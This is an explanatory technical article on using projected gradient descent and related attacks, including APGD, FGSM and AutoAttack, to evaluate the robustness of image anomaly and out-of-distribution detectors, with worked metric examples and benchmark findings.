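# Projected gradient descent attacks as a test of anomaly and out-of-distribution detectors

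## What anomaly detectors do and what an adversarial test asks of them

An anomaly detector scores each input by how unlike normal data it looks and flags those that score too high. Machine learning systems need this check because a trained model produces an answer for any input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the selfie, but without a detector it labels it as some dish. In a self-driving car, the same kind of check would return control to the driver when the camera records a scene unlike anything in the training data.

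Most published results describe how detectors perform on inputs that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial test checks whether a detector still works when someone alters the inputs to make it fail, by amounts that should not matter to a human observer. One such attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), alters an input in many small steps while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Data*, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) found that PGD was the most common attack in the literature.

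### From an image to a score to a decision

CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers at the same size. When a neural network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images is given a house number 7, none of the ten classes fits, but the network still outputs ten probabilities that sum to 1. This is because its last step, the softmax function, turns any set of raw outputs into probabilities. The largest might be 0.62, for "truck".

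For this network, a CIFAR-10 photograph is an inlier, the kind of input the detector should accept, and the house number is an outlier, the kind it should flag. The literature also calls them "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest way to tell the two apart, which is to look at the largest probability. Subtracting it from 1 gives an outlier score. The house number scores 0.38, while a clear photograph of a truck, on which the network puts 0.97, scores 0.03.

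A threshold then turns the score into a decision. In the notation of *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for such detectors, the detector flags an input x if its score S(x) is at least λ and accepts it otherwise. With λ at 0.30, it flags the house number and accepts the truck. Whoever deploys the detector has to choose λ.

A classifier's largest class probability, taken at face value, is a poor guide to its confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it picked. Their detector still worked fairly well, because real digits usually received an even higher probability. A detector needs to rank outliers as more anomalous than inliers, and the absolute values of its scores matter much less.

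Some other scores measure the distance between an input's internal features and those of the training data, and some estimate how probable the input is under a model of the data. These probability estimates can be misleading even without an attacker. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports that advanced generative models trained on CIFAR-10 may assign higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

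### Neighbouring tasks

"Anomaly detection" in the narrow sense usually means learning from normal data alone and treating that data as a single class. In the typical case, a detector for a production-line camera learns what sound parts look like and flags scratches and dents, without sorting the sound parts into types. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this one-class setting as the extreme case in which the number of known classes is one.

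Out-of-distribution detection is usually added to a classifier with several classes, as in the house-number example, and must not reduce the classifier's accuracy. An input normally counts as an outlier because of its content, not its appearance. Zhang and colleagues argue that a blurry dog is still a dog, so a detector that flags it has made a mistake. However, researchers use the term loosely, and Zhang and colleagues count confusing terminology among the field's main problems. Novelty detection and open-set recognition are names for closely related tasks, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) still relies on a taxonomy to separate them.

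Detecting adversarial examples is a different task from out-of-distribution detection. Suppose someone alters a photograph of a cat very slightly so that the classifier answers "dog". A detector of adversarial examples should flag the altered photograph, but an out-of-distribution detector should accept it, because it still shows a cat and cats are among the ten classes. To keep the two tasks separate, Karunanayake and colleagues reserve "robust OOD detection" for detectors that must continue to sort inliers from outliers while an attacker tries to mislead the detector itself.

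### Two errors and two measures

A detector can flag an inlier (a false alarm) or accept an outlier (a miss). Five invented inputs can illustrate the trade-off between these errors.

| Input | Group | Largest class probability | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | inlier | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Cat | inlier | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Blurred bird | inlier | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| House number 7 | outlier | 0.62 | 0.38 |
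| House number 3 | outlier | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With the threshold at 0.30, the detector catches both house numbers but raises a false alarm on the bird. At 0.50, it no longer flags the bird but misses the 7. No threshold gets all five right, because the bird scores above the 7.

Plain accuracy is a bad summary of such a detector. If 990 of 1,000 inputs are inliers, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches no outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of outliers the detector flags against the share of inliers it flags, as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a random outlier scores above a random inlier, with ties counting as half.

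Comparing every outlier in the table with every inlier gives six pairs. The 7, at 0.38, ranks as more anomalous than the truck and the cat but less anomalous than the bird. The 3 ranks as more anomalous than all three. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 83%. If the bird had also scored exactly 0.38, its pair with the 7 would count as half, and the AUROC would be 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a figure below 50% means that the score tends to rank inliers as more anomalous than outliers.

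FPR95 instead uses a single threshold. It is the share of outliers the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of inliers, so lower is better. With only three inliers, accepting two would be 67%, so the detector has to accept all three, and the threshold must be just above the bird's score of 0.45. The detector then accepts the 7 but rejects the 3, so FPR95 is one out of two, or 50%. Real test sets are larger and allow finer steps. Zhang and colleagues test on 9,000 CIFAR-10 images, where a 95% threshold would accept 8,550 and flag 450.

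On real data, the simple softmax score does fairly well. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects three published AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, ranging from 89.9% to 91.8%. This means that in roughly one pair out of ten, the detector scores the house number as more normal than the photograph. Newer methods do better. *AOE* (2026) reports 97.0% on a group of outlier sets that are easy to tell from CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that trains the classifier with sample outliers. All of these figures are for unaltered images.

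### Which way the score points

From here on, a higher score always means a more anomalous input. Zhang and colleagues use this convention, as do Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*. Other papers give inliers higher scores, including *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022), and their scores need a sign change before any comparison.

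The choice doesn't affect AUROC as long as it is applied consistently. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that reversing both the sign of the score and which group counts as "positive" leaves the value unchanged, because P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S and E are scores from the two groups. Reversing only one of them turns the 83% in the example into 17%.

FPR95 is more sensitive to which group is treated as positive. The definition above uses inliers, as does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich use outliers, as do Zhang and colleagues, so their FPR95 is the share of inliers that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. On the five inputs, the detector must then catch both house numbers, which lowers the threshold to 0.38. The bird is the only false alarm, and FPR95 is 33% instead of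 the 50% given by the other definition. The choice can differ even when papers follow the same benchmark. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) follows OpenOOD v1.5 in its ImageNet experiments but treats inliers as positive. Anyone comparing FPR95 across papers therefore has to check first which group each paper treats as positive.

### Small changes and how to find them

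A CIFAR-10 image x is a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels, scaled here from 0 to 1. An adversarial perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to x to get x + δ. The attacker must keep the size of δ within a perturbation budget ε.

There are two common ways to measure that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacked classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Moving all 3,072 values in an image by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget lets an attacker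 shift one colour value by half the scale if the others stay fixed, which the ℓ∞ budget would not allow.

The budget is meant to keep the right answer fixed. Croce and colleagues use budgets small enough that the true label should not change. The same reasoning applies to detectors, because a house number with slightly different pixels is still a house number, and the detector should still flag it. As Croce and colleagues concede, withstanding such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient; a real attacker might rotate or recolour the image.

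The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges that white-box access is a very strong assumption, made in order to test a system against the worst case. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that the white-box setting has become the most common in research because it allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement of a defence.

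White-box access gives the attacker the gradient of the score with respect to the input. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) distinguishes white-box attacks from other attacks by their access to model parameters and gradients. For the CIFAR-10 detector, the gradient is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, that show how fast the outlier score changes with that value. An attack uses the gradient to adjust the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights.

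Tiny changes to many colour values can add up to a large change in the score. If the slopes average 0.005 in size, moving one colour value by 8/255 shifts the score by a negligible 0.00016 or so. Moving all 3,072 values by that amount, each in the direction its slope indicates, shifts it by about 0.48, which is more than the whole score of the house number 7. This calculation assumes that the score is a linear function of the pixels. Real networks are not linear, so PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

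Adversarial training, the most common defence, runs such an attack while the model is learning and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. NIST lists it among the most promising defences but notes that it tends to lower accuracy.

### Why a test of the classifier will not do

A classifier's failures are judged one image at a time. Croce and colleagues define an attack on an image as successful when an allowed perturbation makes the classifier mislabel it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that no allowed perturbation can make the classifier mislabel.

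A house number has no correct label among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so this definition does not apply to it. An attacker could leave the answer at "truck" and raise its probability from 0.62 to 0.99, which lowers the outlier score from 0.38 to 0.01 and makes the detector accept the house number. Conversely, if an attack turns the cat into a "dog" with the same probability of 0.90, the classifier has failed but the outlier score is unchanged. Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise earlier defences because their developers attacked the classification model and drew conclusions about the detector. They propose an end-to-end attack instead, which targets the final score the detector uses to decide.

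Such an attack can raise the scores of inliers to cause false alarms, or lower the scores of outliers to cause misses. The effect on AUROC and FPR95 depends on the other scores, since both metrics compare inliers with outliers. If the attacker raises the cat's score in the table from 0.10 to 0.35, a threshold of 0.30 produces a new false alarm, but AUROC stays at 83% because the cat still scores below both house numbers. Raising the score to 0.40 puts the cat above the house number 7, and AUROC falls to 67%.

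## How projected gradient descent attacks work

In PGD, the attacker chooses a quantity J to increase, follows its gradient in small steps, and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Against a classifier, J is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. Against a detector, J can be the outlier score if the image is an inlier, or the negative of that score if the image is an outlier. The word "descent" fits because increasing J is the same as decreasing −J.

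### One run, line by line

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the attack its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The procedure below is the ℓ∞ version, with an added record of the best image found so far.

```
Input: image x, budget ε, step size α, steps N, restarts R, objective J

best ← x
repeat R times:
    z ← x + u, with each u_i drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε]
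    z ← clip(z, 0, 1)
    repeat N times:
        if J(z) > J(best): best ← z
        g ← gradient of J at z
        z ← z + α · sign(g)
        z ← clip(z, x − ε, x + ε)
        z ← clip(z, 0, 1)
    if J(z) > J(best): best ← z
return best
```

In an attack on a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the random start moves a colour value of 100, on the scale from 0 to 255, to somewhere between 92 and 108. The attack is restarted because another starting point may lead to a different peak of J. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran 20 steps from each of three random starts and kept the worst result for each image.

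The attacker next computes the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and keeps only the sign of each slope. If the slope at this colour value is positive, the value moves from 95 to 97, however steep the slope is. As long as J is roughly linear over such a short distance, no other step that changes each value by at most α raises J more. Sign steps also make the step size easier to choose, which is why Mądry and colleagues used them. A value whose slope is exactly zero doesn't change, so the whole image stays the same if all its slopes are zero, as can happen with some outliers.

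The two clipping lines are the "projection" in the method's name. If the value is at 107 and the step takes it to 109, the first clip returns it to 108, the edge of the budget. The second clip keeps every value within the valid colour range, so one that started at 3 can fall to 0 but not to −5. Both clips apply to each value separately, and together they produce the allowed image closest to the one the step produced.

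J can fall from one step to the next, because a step of fixed length may overshoot a peak. An attack that returns its last image can therefore discard a better one found earlier. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench* that many existing implementations return the last image. Keeping the best one takes almost no extra computation, since the forward pass computes J anyway.

### Why an attack moves the score further than noise

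With a linear score, the earlier estimate of how tiny changes add up becomes exact. Let S(x) = w·x + b, with 3,072 inputs and every weight equal to +0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative, which raises the score by

ε‖w‖₁ = 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

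Now let a coin toss decide at each input whether to add or subtract ε. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is

ε‖w‖₂ = 0.0314 × √3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.017.

The attack moves the score 55 times as far as the noise does, although both change every input by the same amount. So a detector that tolerates random noise of size ε may still fail under an attack of the same size.

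Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that the attack's effect can grow in proportion to the number of inputs while the limit on each input stays the same. The effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for the ImageNet dataset, has 150,528 colour values. With the same weights and limit on each input, the attack would move the score by 47, while noise would move it by about 0.12.

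### The ℓ2 version

An ℓ2 budget, which limits straight-line distance, changes three lines of the algorithm:

```
start:    z ← x + ε · v / ‖v‖₂, with v drawn from a Gaussian distribution
step:     z ← z + α · g / ‖g‖₂
project:  δ ← z − x;  if ‖δ‖₂ > ε: z ← x + ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂
```

The starting rule is the one that *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) describes for AutoAttack, a set of attacks discussed below. The step now follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, so colour values with steeper slopes move further. The projection shortens any perturbation that exceeds the budget, without changing its direction. Clipping to the pixel range still comes last. It can only bring the image closer to the original, so the perturbation stays within the budget.

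The best ℓ2 attack on the linear score changes it by ε‖w‖₂. With the RobustBench budget of ε = 0.5, the score changes by about 0.28, while each colour value changes by only 2.3/255.

### Choosing the step size

If the steps are too short, the attack never uses the whole budget, and if they are too long, it overshoots the peaks of J. A common rule is α = 2.5ε/N, where N is the number of steps, which gives 2/255 for ε = 8/255 and N = 10. The farthest a colour value may have to move is 2ε, from one edge of its range to the other (92 to 108 in the example above). Eight steps cover that distance, leaving two for adjustments. In a later version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues used this rule with 100 steps so that a run could reach the boundary of the ε-ball (the set of images within the budget) from any starting point and still move along it.

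Settings that suit one budget can fail at another. *QShield* (2026), a paper on hybrid quantum-classical networks, contrasts the rule with the defaults of the attack library Torchattacks, which are ten steps of 2/255. It lists budgets at which that step is 1/16 of ε, a quarter of ε and the whole of ε. When ε is 32/255, the largest of these budgets, ten steps cover only 20/255, so a run that starts at the original image cannot use the full budget. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that, in practice, some standard step sizes gave an effective budget well below the stated one. An evaluator can catch this by measuring the final perturbations.

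The 2.5ε/N rule ensures that the attack can cross the ball, but it doesn't give the best step size. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared step sizes between ε and ε/75 over 150 iterations, taking the best of ten random starts each time. For ℓ∞, ε/10 did best on average, which adds up to 15ε over 150 iterations, six times the rule's total of 2.5ε. For ℓ2, the best or nearly best step size was ε/4. Durgule's 20 steps of 0.25ε add up to 5ε, twice the rule's total.

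### From one step to many

An attacker needs only one step against the linear score. Its gradient is w everywhere, so x + ε·sign(w) is already the best allowed image (if clipping to the pixel range doesn't interfere). The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the same single step to a network:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x)).

FGSM computes only one gradient but assumes that the gradient at x holds across the whole perturbation budget. The basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) avoids that assumption by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each one. PGD, as Mądry and colleagues use it, adds a random start.

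Their accuracy results for a wide network on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, show how much the extra steps matter.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images (middle row) was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, because FGSM produces a narrow set of perturbations and the network had overfitted to them. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero, so an evaluator who tested it with FGSM alone would have wrongly judged it highly robust.

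### The case for PGD as a "first-order" adversary

Mądry and colleagues set out attack and defence as two halves of one problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in 𝒮 of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, 𝒮 the set of allowed perturbations, L the loss, y the correct class and E the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is adversarial training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even on the worst perturbation. A low enough inner maximum would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the network. But nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. The loss has many peaks, and a method that follows gradients could stop at a low one.

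To see how serious this was, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The runs ended at different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, and none was exceptionally high. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients ("first-order" information) will not find much better peaks than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack.

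Madry et al. conceded that the loss might have isolated higher peaks. Their adversarially trained MNIST network kept 91.8% accuracy against a 100-step attack with one starting point, but 89.3% with 20. This calls for some caution, because the peaks may be similar in height, but small differences still decide whether some images are misclassified.

In the second result, ℓ2 PGD attacks seemed unable to break the same network, even at a distance of 4.5. The first version of the paper described this as considerable resistance, but the later version retracts that interpretation. Perturbations of that size can change which digit a person sees, so real robustness was unlikely, and an attack that uses no gradients showed that the network was much more brittle than it had seemed under PGD. The network's first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which probably kept PGD from finding useful gradients.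 The conjecture concerns what an attacker can do with gradients, so it gives little assurance when the gradients are misleading, a problem known as gradient masking.

The min-max problem also explains why PGD is useful in adversarial training. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for ordinary networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments. In the 2018 conference version, Mądry and colleagues estimate that a k-step attack multiplies training time by k + 1.

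PGD is quick to run when used only for testing, and the code fits on half a page. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) calls it the most popular way to test robustness, because it takes little computation and works well in many cases. It requires a lot of computation when evaluators follow advice to run thousands of iterations per image. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* proposes ending a run once it starts to cycle, which saves much of the time and gives exactly the same robustness estimate.

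### Letting the attack set its own step size

Croce and Hein found that running PGD for more iterations often achieves little. With a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and such small steps don't give better results either. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

One earlier improvement was momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next. Durgule credits Dong and colleagues with showing that this steadies the direction of the attack and makes it more effective. Auto-PGD, or APGD, which Croce and Hein introduced, combines momentum with an automatic step size. Each iteration first takes an ordinary PGD step from x_k to a provisional point z, and then computes

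x_(k+1) = P( x_k + 0.75 (z − x_k) + 0.25 (x_k − x_(k−1)) ),

where P is the projection onto the allowed set.

The step size starts at 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole ball in one move. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve it. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of six. For a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The algorithm halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

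- Fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised J.
- The best value of J has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the algorithm did not halve the step there.

So the attack halves the initial step size if fewer than 17 of the first 22 iterations raise J. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. The early iterations explore the ball, and the later ones refine the best candidate. The user has to choose only the number of iterations.

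Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the networks, but the average gain was small. The best single version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, and APGD reduced it to 54.00%. Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered the figure for APGD to 48.53%, so on these networks a better loss strengthened the attack far more than a better step size did.

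### A loss that ignores the scale of the outputs

The trouble with cross-entropy appears when a network is very confident. Write z_i for the network's raw output for class i (its "logit") and p_i for the probability that softmax computes from it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i ∇z_i.

If p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is every term of the gradient. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the gradient can round to exactly 0, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow.

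A developer can make the gradient vanish without making the network any safer. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10, the next two largest logits are 6 and 2, and the other seven are 0. Then p_y is about 0.98 and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but p_y rounds to 1 and the gradient disappears. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose logits had this problem. Its accuracy was 81.30% without an attack and 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, which looks like near-complete robustness. A targeted attack with their new loss reduced it to 41.16%.

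That loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3),

where z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator measures the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, and the loss turns positive only when the network misclassifies the image. The denominator cancels the scale. In the example, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and it remains −0.5 after multiplication by 100.

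A targeted version aims at one chosen wrong class t:

DLR_t(x, y) = − (z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2).

Both formulas require a correct class y, which outliers lack, so they don't apply to outliers. APGD's step-size rule can be applied directly to outlier scores because it requires only a number to maximize.

### AutoAttack

Since no single attack works on every model, Croce and Hein combined four into a fixed set called AutoAttack, with no settings for the user to tune:

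1. APGD with cross-entropy runs once, for 100 iterations.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss runs once against each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, the "fast adaptive boundary" attack from the 2019 paper on step sizes, also runs against nine wrong classes. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, where PGD looks for the most damaging one within a budget.
4. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's outputs but no gradients, and it may query the model 5,000 times per image.

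An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Melis and colleagues explain that the attacks run in this order and that only images that survive one attack go on to the next.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. In the exceptional case, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the network's developers had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts and 200 iterations. Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network had a fairly small drop, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The PGD evaluation of that network had been roughly correct, but PGD evaluations of many later networks had greatly overestimated their accuracy under attack.

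Different attacks failed on different networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. On another, FAB did not reduce accuracy, whereas Square Attack reduced it from 79.28% to 20.44%. Plain PGD at fixed settings is a single attack with a single loss, so high accuracy under it may only mean that it was the wrong attack for the model.

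One argument is that a better single attack would be enough. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) accepts that relying on one method often overestimates robustness, but says recent single attacks have outperformed AutoAttack. According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), one group traced much of the overestimation to rounding errors in the gradients. That group's attack achieved results in 100 iterations comparable to those AutoAttack achieved in 4,900.

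### What the attack benchmarks found

Developers of new attacks usually report that their attacks outperform older ones, but they test on different models and with different amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks on equal terms. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code, against five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

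For every image, they recorded the smallest perturbation with which each attack succeeded. Plotting a network's accuracy against the size of the perturbation gives a falling curve, and a stronger attack makes it fall sooner. The smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image defines the best known curve. An attack's score on a network is

(A₀ − A_attack) / (A₀ − A_best),

where A_attack and A_best are the areas under the two curves. A₀ is the area that would result if accuracy stayed at its clean level up to the point where the best curve reaches zero. Suppose A₀ is 0.09, the best known area is 0.03 and an attack's area is 0.036. The attack then scores 0.054/0.06, or 90%.

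For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the targeted version of APGD ranked first with 97.6%, followed by the cross-entropy version with 97.5%, the basic iterative method with 94.6%, and plain PGD. FGSM scored 62.9%. The plain iterative attacks were thus not far behind APGD when given many passes and a search over budgets. Still, none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and none reached 100%, which supports combining several attacks.

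The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes, APGD scored about 26% in the library ART and 90.9% in the original code. ART's default was five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes too early. On ImageNet with ℓ∞ budgets, the original APGD scored 39.1% using cross-entropy, while the version in the library AdvLib scored 97% using the DLR loss. A report that names only "APGD" or "PGD" therefore omits details that can determine the result.

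Melis and colleagues tested how much each part of AutoAttack contributes by switching attacks, random starts and other options on and off, using four robust CIFAR-10 models and 1,000 images. The table gives the share of images broken and the average number of forward and backward passes per image for two of the models, at ε = 8/255 without random starts. The first is a large adversarially trained network, and the second is a sparse network whose defence works by obscuring its gradients.

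| Attacks run | Adversarially trained: broken | Passes | Obscured gradients: broken | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the adversarially trained network, the last two attacks broke no further images and more than quadrupled the computation. The other two adversarially trained models gave almost the same results, and random starts generally changed the results by about 0.1 points or less. On the network with obscured gradients, Square Attack broke another 10.9% of the images. Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for ordinary robust models and the full set when someone suspects obscured gradients. That advice is harder to follow for a new defence, because its developers may not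 know whether it obscures gradients.

Some researchers already run a shortened version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the iterations from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. Its reported accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. An error of that size hardly matters when all the models compared are tested the same way, but it can change the ranking of models with similar scores from different papers.

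*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), the most recent benchmark work, selects both the attacks and the number of passes each one gets, instead of fixing them in advance. It assembles sets of minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest successful perturbation, as FAB does. A greedy procedure divides a total number of passes among the attacks, at each step choosing the increase that most improves the estimate per added pass. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes, because more would rarely help.

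They tested the resulting sets on 13 defences that they had not used to choose them. For ℓ2, a set limited to 4,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For ℓ∞, the figure reached 10 of 13, so AutoAttack was still stronger on some models. The ranking of the defences also depended heavily on the perturbation budget, ε. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the RobustBench value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models by at least two under ℓ∞.

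## Deciding which inputs are attacked and how far they may change

PGD can be run on any image with any perturbation budget, so an evaluator has to choose both beforehand. The same detector can look robust or useless depending on these choices.

### Four test conditions

An attacker can raise the scores of inliers, lower the scores of outliers, or do both. Testing on unaltered images adds a fourth condition. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) illustrates the three attacks with a self-driving car that slows down when its detector flags the scene.

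| Condition | Effect on the score | Resulting error | What happens to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | only the detector's ordinary errors | it mostly behaves as intended |
| Inliers attacked | inliers score higher | false alarms | it slows down on a clear road |
| Outliers attacked | outliers score lower | misses | it keeps its speed in dense fog |
| Both attacked | both | both | its warnings mean little either way |

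An attacker who wants to disrupt a system can attack inliers, for instance to make a car reject a genuine stop sign, while one who wants to get something past the detector can attack outliers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call attacking both more speculative, because the attacker must be able to tamper with normal and abnormal scenes alike.

A one-sided test is appropriate when the attacker can alter only one group of inputs or gains from only one kind of error. On a photo-sharing site, people who post banned material have a reason to alter it, while people who post holiday pictures do not. An evaluator testing the site's filter can therefore attack only the outliers, but should still report false alarms on clean inliers, because a filter could catch every outlier by flagging everything. If the concern is that an attacker will disrupt normal operation by getting ordinary inputs flagged, the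 evaluator should attack the inliers.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues run all four conditions but consider the one-sided tests more reasonable in practice. They include the two-sided test to show how far an attack can move the scores.

At a fixed threshold, the two-sided test adds no information to the two one-sided tests. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, define the detector's error under attack as

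½ × (share of inliers that some allowed δ gets flagged + share of outliers that some allowed δ gets accepted).

Each share depends on only one group, so an evaluator can measure the shares separately and add them. AUROC can't be split this way because it compares the two groups with each other.

### Detectors trained against one kind of attack

The first attacks on detectors targeted outliers. Chen and colleagues cite two papers from 2019, *Analyzing the Robustness of Open-World Machine Learning* by Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, and *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf. Hein and colleagues also proposed a defence, ACET, which trains a classifier on clean inliers and attacked outliers so that it spreads its probability evenly over the classes when given an attacked outlier.

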